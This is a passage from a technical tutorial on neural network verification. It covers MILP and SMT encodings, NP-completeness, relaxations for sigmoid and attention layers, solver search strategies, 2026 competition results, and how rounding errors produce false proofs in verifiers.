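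Bounds that are too wide still give an exact encoding, but they loosen its linear relaxation. With l = −10 and u = 10, the relaxation allows y to reach 11 instead of 3, so the solver has more work to do. Many descriptions of the encoding use a single large constant M for every neuron. The tutorial warns that an M that is too small gives incorrect results, while one that is too large causes numerical trouble, because the solver tolerates tiny errors in 0/1 variables and multiplying by M makes those errors large.

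A bound that is too narrow makes UNSAT answers unreliable, but SAT answers remain trustworthy because every solution that survives is still a real input with its real output. With u = 0.7, for instance, the solver could correctly refute the claim that y stays below 1 by returning (0.6, 0), where y = 1.2. With a relaxation, UNSAT is reliable but a SAT answer may be an artefact. Missing behaviour is the more dangerous error, since a false proof gives the user no counterexample to check by running the network.

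The MILP encoding contains numerical bounds, so the program that computes them is part of the trusted base for a MILP proof, along with the MILP solver. The SMT formula itself contains no such bounds, but in practice SMT-based verifiers also use them to discard cases early, and Marabou adds new ones at every step of its search.

### Why the cases are hard to avoid

A good encoding can reduce the number of cases, but the general problem remains NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange do not doubt the result, but they found and closed gaps in both halves of the original proof.

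To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used a counterexample as the short proof. They guess an input, run the network and check the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and their argument did not rule out networks whose only counterexamples need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. This guess takes one bit per neuron and leaves a set of linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. In the worked example, guessing "both active" leaves 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 with x₁ ≤ 1, which has no solution. When the constraints do have a solution, a standard theorem says that they have one with a reasonable number of digits, so a short counterexample exists.

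The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has. For example, a network with a thousand inputs and ten ReLUs needs at most 1,024 sets of linear constraints.

The other half of the proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether any assignment satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

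(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have the values p, q and r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output y adds up the clauses, so it equals 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A verifier that could quickly decide whether y can reach 3 would also quickly solve the 3-SAT problem.

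The flaw is that a network's inputs are real numbers, and a box constraint can't restrict them to 0 and 1. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1½ and every clause counts as satisfied. This happens for any 3-SAT problem, including those with no solution.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with a small extra network for each one,

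ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

where ε is a small number. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 this happens only within ε of either end. Sälzer and Lange showed that it happens for every x in between as well. At x = ½ both ReLUs are inactive and the output is 0, so the all-½ input passes the test and the translation fails. Their replacement is

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

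This equals |x − ½| − ½, which for real x is zero only at 0 and 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input makes the translation correct. Katz and colleagues had repaired the gadget differently in a follow-up article. The original constraints allowed inputs that they should have excluded, which is the opposite of the mistake with u = 0.7.

Restricting the network's design doesn't remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange fit the whole translation into one hidden layer and one output:

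y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. With inputs between 0 and 1, each variable adds at most ½, which it reaches only at 0 or 1. Each unsatisfied clause subtracts 1. The example has four variables and three clauses, so it takes 11 ReLUs. Its output y can reach 2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The problem remains hard even if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

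The hardness proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, so a particular trained network is not necessarily hard to verify. Reluplex, for example, settled most of its ACAS Xu queries.

NP-completeness means that verification has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, that is, if every problem in NP has one. It doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time, although the tutorial describes an exponential worst case as unavoidable. Whether P = NP was publicly still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on what would be at stake if AI solved the question. Even if P ≠ NP, verification could take less than exponential time, because some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, long a standard assumption, held that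 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables, n. In October, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm, found by an AI model, that has a running time of 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

This has not made verifiers faster. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Rewriting a verification query as a 3-SAT problem also makes it bigger, which could cancel the theoretical gain.

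### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Both exact encodings rely on the ReLU being made of two straight pieces. They extend to any activation made of finitely many straight pieces, but many networks use curved ones. The sigmoid, σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and no finite set of linear cases reproduces it exactly. A verifier can instead enclose the curve between straight lines, which gives a relaxation.

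Replace both ReLUs in the worked example with sigmoids. The largest possible y is then 2σ(1), or about 1.4621, at (1, 0). Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2σ(2), about 1.762. A single line that stays above the curve for all z between −2 and 2 does much better:

σ(z) ≤ 0.1967z + 0.5345

Adding this bound for the two neurons gives y ≤ 0.3934x₁ + 1.069, which is at most 1.4624. This proves y stays below 1.47 without case analysis, so a tight proof is possible even with a curved activation.

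The line is the curve's tangent at z = 1 with its coefficients rounded up. If a program rounded them down to 0.196 and 0.534, the line would pass through 0.730 at z = 1, below the sigmoid's true value of about 0.7311. The constraints would then exclude real behaviour, as the wrong bound did. A relaxation is sound only if it contains the curve over the whole range of z, which again depends on correct bounds for z.

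The relaxation makes verification incomplete. If a counterexample is an artefact of the relaxation, the verifier can tighten the relaxation and try again. Marabou's MILP encoding uses only a relaxation for such functions, but for sigmoid and tanh, Marabou also offers a refinement mode that adds linear constraints where the relaxation was too loose. α,β-CROWN extends its branch and bound to general curved functions, splitting the problem into smaller ranges on which straight lines fit better. These methods settle many queries, but they lack the completeness guarantee of exact ReLU encodings. PyRAT's developers, for instance, claim completeness only for ReLU networks, although their tool also accepts sigmoids and softmax.

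Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by replacing each score z with eᶻ and dividing by the total. If it is the last layer of a classifier and the property depends only on which class ranks first, the encoding can omit it without any approximation. The exponential preserves the order of the scores, and so does dividing them all by the same total. Softmax can't be omitted this way if the property concerns the weights themselves, such as a requirement that the network is never more than 90% confident.

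Transformers, the design behind large language models, use softmax in their attention layers, in the middle of the network, so the encoding cannot drop it. Attention computes scores by multiplying values derived from the input, applies softmax to turn the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average other values that also depend on the input. The encoding must therefore handle products of two variables as well as exponentials.

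One such product is w = p·v, where the weight p lies between 0 and 1 and the value v between −1 and 1. Since p and 1 − v are never negative, p(1 − v) ≥ 0, which gives w ≤ p. In the same way, (1 − p)(1 + v) ≥ 0 gives w ≤ 1 + v − p. Two similar inequalities bound w from below. All four are linear and hold for every true product, but they are loose. At p = ½ and v = 0, the true product is 0, but the inequalities allow anything from −½ to ½.

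The errors from separate products also add up. If two values are both 1, their weighted average must be 1, but intervals that let each weight, p₁ and p₂, range from 0 to 1 independently allow any result from 0 to 2. Adding the constraint p₁ + p₂ = 1 restores the right answer here, but the encoding has to include it. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both accept transformers and handle these operations with relaxations. An UNSAT answer is still sound if every relaxation is correct, but the looseness builds up over many layers and makes the verifier more likely to end without an answer.

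### Allowing a small error

Another approach keeps the curved functions in the query and uses a solver that decides the constraints only up to a small tolerance, δ. *Verisig* (2018) uses this approach to verify systems controlled by sigmoid networks. It translates the network into a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous change with discrete steps. Loosening every constraint by δ makes verification decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with an answer.

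If the loosened constraints have no solution, the original ones have none either, so UNSAT is still a proof. SAT means only that the network violates the property or comes close to violating it. In the sigmoid version of the worked example, the claim that y stays below 1.463 is true by a margin of about 0.0009. If the solver may loosen the output constraint by 0.01, the query becomes y ≥ 1.453, which (1, 0) satisfies. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the query is UNSAT, which proves the claim.

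When a true property has zero margin, the loosened query has a solution however small the tolerance δ is. For example, σ(x) ≤ ½ for every x from −1 to 0, but σ(0) = ½, so x = 0 satisfies the loosened query for any δ > 0. A person can settle this case at once because the sigmoid is increasing, but in a large network nobody may know whether a persistent near-violation is a real failure or a limit that the network reaches without exceeding.

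For networks, "up to a small error" can mean two things. *Verisig* loosens every constraint, including those inside the network. Isac and colleagues instead show how to express a query as a question about a single output, and apply the tolerance there. They do this by adding a few neurons that combine the query's conditions. To test whether p and q are both at least 0, for example, the added neurons compute −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q), which is zero if they are and negative otherwise. A tolerance on this output does not determine how far each inner neuron may deviate, and Isac and colleagues leave the relationship between the two definitions for future work. Citing earlier work, they report that the single-output problem with a tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. By that measure, curved functions such as the sigmoid move verification into a harder class only if the answer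 has to be exact.

### Exact answers and Tarski's problem

Nobody knows whether a better solver could settle every query about sigmoid networks exactly, because the question leads to an open problem in logic. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He also asked whether this remains true when statements can include the exponential function, which is used to define the sigmoid. That question has been open since the 1950s.

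The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, so every query about a sigmoid network can be written as a statement in Tarski's real arithmetic extended with the exponential function. An algorithm that decides all such statements would also be a sound and complete verifier for sigmoid networks.

Isac and colleagues proved a converse for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, defined as τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Their proof builds the logarithm out of these functions. For x between 0 and 1,

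σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + τ(x) = ln x

because the inverse functions are themselves differences of logarithms, and everything except ln x cancels. For x of at least 1, τ(x − 1) is already ln x. With logarithms the constraints can express multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers, and they can express enough of the exponential to encode Tarski's problem. A verifier that settled every query about such networks would therefore answer Tarski's question.

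This result is limited because the converse needs NLReLU, a requirement that Isac and colleagues hoped to remove in later work. Their paper leaves open whether exact verification is easier than Tarski's problem for networks with only sigmoids. *Verisig* shows that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions about their weights.

The answer for deeper networks is conditional. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof that Tarski's extended theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture limits the algebraic relations that can hold between numbers and their exponentials. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still described the theory's decidability as a conjecture. Even if the theory is decidable, an algorithm that always finishes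 could take far too long on a real network to be useful.

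## Solving the constraints

The worked query is whether y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can be at least 2.5 when x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. SMT solvers, MILP solvers and dedicated verifiers all decide this question, and they must give the same answer if they are complete and free of bugs.

The solvers all start from a relaxation of the query. If the relaxation has a solution that violates the actual ReLU constraints, the solver tightens the relaxation or splits the problem into cases, and tries again.

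### A tree with three leaves

The linear relaxation of the whole query allows y to reach 3, so it can't rule out 2.5. The solver could then split on h₁.

If h₁ is inactive, it equals 0 and y = h₂. Since x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so is y. The solver can finish this case without determining whether h₂ is active.

If h₁ is active, y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂. The relaxation of h₂ gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This bound still reaches 3, so the solver has to split on h₂ as well. If h₂ is active, y = 2x₁, and if h₂ is inactive, y = x₁ + x₂, neither of which exceeds 2.

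```
all inputs: y ≤ 3, split on h₁
├── h₁ inactive: y ≤ 2, closed
└── h₁ active: y ≤ 3, split on h₂
    ├── h₂ inactive: y ≤ 2, closed
    └── h₂ active: y ≤ 2, closed
```

Every input falls into one of the three leaves and no leaf allows y ≥ 2.5, so the query is UNSAT. To return UNSAT, the solver must rule out every leaf, and a proof certificate must justify ruling out each one. A SAT answer needs only one real solution, which is why many verifiers look for a counterexample before they build any tree.

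### Reluplex repairs before it splits

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex assigns a value to every variable and keeps all the equations true. When a variable is outside its bounds, the method moves it back by adjusting other variables in the same equation. If none of those can move in the required direction, the constraints have no solution.

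Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allowed h to differ from max(0, z). In the easier query y ≥ 1.5, for example, all variables start at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so the solver raises h₁ to 1.5. All the linear constraints now hold, but z₁ is still 0, so h₁ isn't the ReLU of z₁.
2. To repair the pair, the solver raises z₁ to 1.5. One way to do this is to set x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5.
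3. That makes z₂ equal to 0.5 while h₂ is still 0. The solver raises h₂ to 0.5, which brings y to 2.

Everything now agrees, and the solver returns SAT with the input (1, 0.5). It never had to split.

With y ≥ 2.5, the repairs cycle without reaching a solution. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, so h₂ must be 0.5, but z₂ is 0. Raising z₂ to 0.5 requires lowering x₂ to 0.5, but that lowers z₁ to 1.5, which no longer matches h₁. Lowering h₁ to 1.5 leaves y 0.5 below its bound again. Reluplex counts these repairs and splits on a ReLU once the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It then builds a tree like the one above.

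The solver also uses its equations to tighten bounds, which can show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. Each of their networks had 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination would have meant 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. For the property about an intruder straight ahead, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, about 1,240 each, and the deepest branch in each network averaged 22 splits.

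Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now handles the pairs together by default. It adds up how far each h is from the ReLU of its z and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the worked query, the total can't fall below 0.5, because y must be at least 2.5 and the true outputs add up to at most 2. Failing to reach zero doesn't by itself prove that no solution exists, since the search may have missed one, so Marabou still has to split. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks on the original Reluplex algorithm.

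### Learning from a failed case

A solver that only splits can repeat the same work. Suppose the two ReLUs belong to a larger network, and the solver has already split on a third one, h₃, that has no effect on y. It would build the three-leaf tree twice, once with h₃ active and once with h₃ inactive. With ten such ReLUs, it would build the tree 1,024 times.

Clause learning prevents this. Whenever a case fails, the solver works out which decisions caused the contradiction and records that they can't occur together. The three leaves give three records, called clauses:

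- h₁ is active.
- h₁ and h₂ are not both active.
- If h₁ is active, so is h₂.

These contradict each other, and none of them involves h₃, so the solver can return UNSAT after three leaves no matter how many irrelevant decisions it made first.

Reluplex has a simpler form of this. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that follows from split 5. It can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once instead of trying the alternatives to each. Ehlers's Planet, from the same year, used a Boolean solver with clause learning to direct the search and linear approximations of the network to detect contradictions early. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is a current verifier of this type. According to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, it follows the design of general SMT solvers but replaces the arithmetic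 part with one that computes bounds on the network.

### Branch and bound in a MILP solver

Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, passes the constraints to a commercial MILP solver. In the worked example, the relaxed problem has its maximum, y = 3, at the input (1, 0). There a₁ and a₂ are both fractional, at 0.75, so the solver branches on a₁.

Setting a₁ = 0 gives a maximum of 2. Setting a₁ = 1 gives a maximum of 3, now at the input (1, 1) with a₂ = 0.5. Since a₂ must be 0 or 1, the solver branches on it and gets a maximum of 2 in both branches. The search tree is the same as before, because fixing a₁ at 1 or 0 is the same decision as making h₁ active or inactive.

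MILP solvers also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that every solution to the original problem satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. A learned clause can be written as a cutting plane, so the difference between clause learning and MILP is partly one of notation. For example, "h₁ and h₂ are not both active" becomes a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, which excludes the relaxed solution a₁ = a₂ = 0.75. BICCOS, a component of the verifier α,β-CROWN, derives its cuts from closed branches in this way.

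General MILP solvers are slow when they need to branch many times. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, the same eight ACAS Xu queries they used to test SMT solvers. Gurobi solved three within about a second, faster than Reluplex on each, and timed out after four hours on the other five. They found from its logs that it was fast exactly when it could avoid branching.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

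Solving a linear program exactly for every case is slow. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, instead computes a bound for each case by passing linear inequalities through the network's layers. This is mostly matrix multiplication, so graphics processors (GPUs) can process many cases together very quickly. The bounds may be looser than those from an exact linear program, so the verifier may have to check more cases, but each one takes far less time.

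The two Greek letters stand for numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α's concern the lower side of the ReLU. For an undecided ReLU, h ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. Suppose the property is that y never falls below −0.5. Adding the inequality for the two neurons gives

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂)

When both α's are 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. When both are ½, it is x₁, which can be as low as −1. When both are 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which proves the property. The verifier uses gradient ascent to search for α values that raise the lower bound.

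The β's bring in what a split has established. Take the case where both ReLUs are inactive, so z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Ordinary propagation ignores these constraints and knows only that x₁ ≤ 1. For any β's that aren't negative, however,

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂

because the amounts subtracted are zero or negative. With both β's at ½, the right-hand side becomes x₁ − ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂), which is 0. The bound improves from 1 to 0, without a linear program.

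Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, apart from rounding errors. If the optimiser stops early or settles on poor values, the verifier will at worst do unnecessary splitting.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

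### When the tree explodes

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of k copies of the worked network, each with its own two inputs. Each copy gives at most 2, so the total can't reach 2k + 0.5. But any copy that the solver hasn't fully resolved may contribute 3 to the relaxed bound, enough to push it past that threshold. The solver can therefore close a case only when every copy has reached one of its three leaves. This gives 3ᵏ leaves in total, which is 59,049 for ten copies and about 3.5 billion for twenty, even though a network of twenty copies has only 40 ReLUs.

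Clause learning doesn't help here, because every contradiction depends on decisions in all the copies. The solver can instead use a cut, first proving that each copy's output is at most 2 and then adding these bounds as constraints. This takes three leaves per copy, or 60 for twenty copies. Trained networks rarely split into independent parts like this, and solvers have no general method for identifying which intermediate facts are worth proving.

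Verifiers can still solve some queries that have an enormous number of combinations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 random 3-SAT problems written as ReLU networks, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each. Four verifiers settled all 100 problems with a limit of about 100 seconds per query, although 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Under the same limit, PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable problems and NNV proved none. Ordinary SAT solvers can easily solve random problems of this size, so the benchmark is far from the worst case.

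### What tight bounds save

Each ReLU that the bounds settle halves the number of combinations. In the worked example, better bounds remove the tree altogether. The first relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any solution with y ≥ 2.5 must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. The solver can discard three-quarters of the square. In the remaining quarter, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two gives

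y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

The query is UNSAT, and proving this takes no splits. α,β-CROWN's developers added a technique of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, they say it more than halved both problem size and running time on queries about the stability of neural controllers.

The method needs some margin to finish. If the query were y > 2, each round would only halve the remaining strip of inputs, so the process would never end. Checking the three leaves settles that query at once, since the maximum of y in each is exactly 2.

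A smaller input region also fixes more ReLUs as either active or inactive. Around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds to prove robustness to changes of 0.1, but only 6 seconds for changes of 0.01.

Difficulty also depends on how the network is written, so two networks that compute the same function can take very different times to verify. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and rewriting x this way can add two undecided ReLUs to a network without changing what it computes. The tool Relusplitter uses this kind of rewriting to turn easy queries into harder ones for the competition.

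### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also train the network so that its bounds are tight. Certified training computes bounds on the outputs during training and penalises the network when they don't rule out an error. This makes verification much easier, but it often lowers accuracy, and some queries remain hard.

One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six image classifiers trained in this way. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. The two networks below classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the property allows every pixel value to change by up to 2/255.

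| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

These results don't establish which network is more robust. The standard network appears more robust, but the comparison also depends on which queries the verifier can finish before timing out. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. For changes of up to 8/255, only about 1.3% of queries timed out, but both networks classified just 57% to 58% of unchanged images correctly.

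### The 2026 competition

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives all tools the same queries and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. On each benchmark, the best tool's total counts as 100 and the others are scaled in proportion. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and again in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400.

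| Tool | Approach | Score | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | A mixture, including GPU branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Bounds from geometric shapes, with branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning over network bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | Layer-by-layer sets of reachable values | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
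| SuperSimple | Counterexample search and bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in 2025, combine GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. These tools still use the older families of methods as components. α,β-CROWN calls a MILP solver on smaller networks and adds cutting planes, while NeuralSAT combines clause learning with bounds. Vibecheck also includes a MILP solver. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write it over two months, and it finished less than 3% behind a verifier built on years of research.

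SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal program that gives a rough idea of how much the search contributes. It looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then computes bounds without splitting any cases. This settled 46% of the queries, mostly by finding counterexamples. It produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 from α,β-CROWN. Some of that gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed images that simple bounds could already verify.

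The scores depend on which problems people submit. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and most teams adjust their tools to the benchmarks in advance. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning. NeuralSAT's score is low relative to its coverage because it received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, most of them on one benchmark.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

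Verification has become faster since 2017, most clearly on the ACAS Xu queries. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours per network on average; 4 of 45 timed out | under 3 seconds on each of 45 networks |
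| 5 | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | timed out | 1.8 seconds |
| 9 | 28 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

The 2026 times exclude the tool's start-up, which takes PyRAT about 7.5 seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but the networks and properties are the same.

The faster tools also changed some conclusions. Property 7 requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex couldn't determine whether this property holds. The answer is SAT, which means the network sometimes advises a strong turn in that situation.

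Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved it for 42 networks in 2017. The competition checks all 45, and its verifiers found counterexamples for three. If both sets of results are right, the property fails only on the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. The same is true of property 4, which also concerns an intruder directly ahead.

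### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it. These queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. But changing a single pixel leaves most of the early layers unaffected, with at most 576 of about 3.2 million ReLUs affected in the first layer, so a proof for such a query covers a very small part of what the network can do.

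Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. Another has image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. By contrast, no tool proved any robustness property for the traffic-sign classifiers, which have fewer than 2 million parameters. These classifiers use a step function that jumps between −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

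Transformers remain hard to verify even when they are very small. The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers respectively, and each has three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's size. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation layers with a type that is easier to verify. Both classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness properties, which allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

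ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned UNSAT for all 200. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which they found a counterexample, so this result could mean either that ACT is a stronger verifier or that it overlooks errors.

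## Finding wrong answers from solvers

Before ACT produced its 200 proofs about vision transformers, Marabou had also returned UNSAT for every query in that benchmark, in the 2023 competition. No other tool found a counterexample to any of the queries. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's result was unsound because of problems with an external solver it called. Until the problem was discovered, nobody could tell from the scores whether the result was faulty or excellent.

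Some wrong answers come from programming mistakes. Others come from rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, or about 7 in the 32-bit format common on GPUs. As with encoding errors, an error that loosens the constraints can lead to a false counterexample, and one that tightens them can lead to a false proof, which is harder to detect.

### Tolerances and false counterexamples

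Because of rounding, MILP solvers allow small violations of each constraint. By default, Gurobi allows an error of up to 10⁻⁶ in an ordinary constraint (the feasibility tolerance) and lets an integer variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁵ (the integrality tolerance).

In the worked example, y is never more than 2, so the property y < 2.0000005 holds. The query adds the negation, y ≥ 2.0000005. At the input (1, 0) the network outputs exactly 2, which misses this constraint by 0.0000005. That is within the solver's tolerance, so it can return SAT with (1, 0) as its counterexample.

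The allowances also add up. The input bound, the two sums, the two ReLUs, the output equation and the threshold can each be off by a millionth in the same direction. Together, these errors let the solver accept any threshold up to 2.000008. In a deep network, large weights can amplify an early error much further.

The integrality tolerance causes larger errors when the encoding uses one large constant M for every neuron. Suppose M is 1,000,000. The solver counts a = 0.00001 as 0, but the constraint h ≤ M·a then lets an "inactive" neuron output up to 10. At the input (0, 0), the solver can set both neurons' outputs to 1.25, which satisfies the original query y ≥ 2.5 even though the network's real output there is 0.

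Tolerances alone don't make a proof unsound, because they only loosen the constraints. The false counterexamples are easy to catch by replaying them, which means checking that the input lies in the region and running the network on it. Replay gives 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, neither of which violates the property.

### Rounding and false proofs

A solver does much of its work before the main search, in a step called presolve. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' tool, tightens the bounds on each ReLU's input in this step. It starts with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs, and finally runs the full MILP problem for each variable but stops early. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always inactive, MIPVerify replaces its output with zero. The main search never reverses this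 replacement, so if rounding has made a bound too tight, real network behaviour can be left out of the search.

Rounding can invalidate a relaxation in the same way, as in the example of the line above the sigmoid. The errors are much smaller with 64-bit numbers: the closest 64-bit number to ⅔ is too small by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The solver's tolerance will often offset an error of that size, but only because the two errors happen to have opposite effects.

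Reusing a cut can multiply an error. In the network made of twenty copies, the efficient method was to prove once that a copy's output is at most 2, then reuse that bound for every copy. If rounding turns the 2 into 1.999, the upper bound on the total output becomes 39.98, and the solver would wrongly prove that the total stays below 39.99.

Wrong pruning means closing a case that still contains a solution. Suppose the input region is narrowed to x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the query is whether y can reach 1.5. It can, for instance at (1, 0), but only where both ReLUs are active. In the other two leaves of the tree, y is at most 1. A solver that closes the "both active" leaf therefore wrongly returns UNSAT. On the full square, the same bug would not change the answer, because the other leaves also contain solutions, such as (1, −1).

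A verifier can also misinterpret the output of a correct solver. MILP solvers stop once their best solution is close enough to their proven bound, by default within 0.01% in Gurobi. When maximising y, the solver could stop with a solution of 1.9999 and an upper bound of 2. If the verifier uses the solution instead of the bound, it will certify that y stays below 1.99995, even though y could be as high as 2.

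Replay is no help with any of these errors, since an UNSAT answer includes no input to run.

### What MIPVerify missed in 2021

Zombori and colleagues took the classifier of handwritten digits for which Tjeng and colleagues had found a misclassified neighbour for 4.38% of the test images. They altered it so that every correctly classified image also had such a neighbour. When they ran MIPVerify again, it still reported 4.38% instead of the correct 100%, because of rounding inside the MILP solver. On a much smaller network, MIPVerify gave the same kind of false proof with all three solvers they tried: the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX, and the open-source GLPK.

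Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on four other verifiers. On the altered digit classifier, Neurify declared all 1,000 images it processed safe. Of 980 images, nnenum wrongly proved 180 robust and gave no verdict on the rest, while RefinePoly wrongly proved 33 of 980. Only ReluVal, which computes with intervals, gave no wrong answers, but its results come from the small network alone because it couldn't process the digit classifier. Its code also handled some rounding unreliably, and Zombori and colleagues expected that a network designed to mislead it would do so.

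Szász and colleagues later pointed out that sound verifiers based on bound propagation lack this weakness of MILP solvers. RefinePoly's result is consistent with that, because RefinePoly combines bound propagation with a MILP solver.

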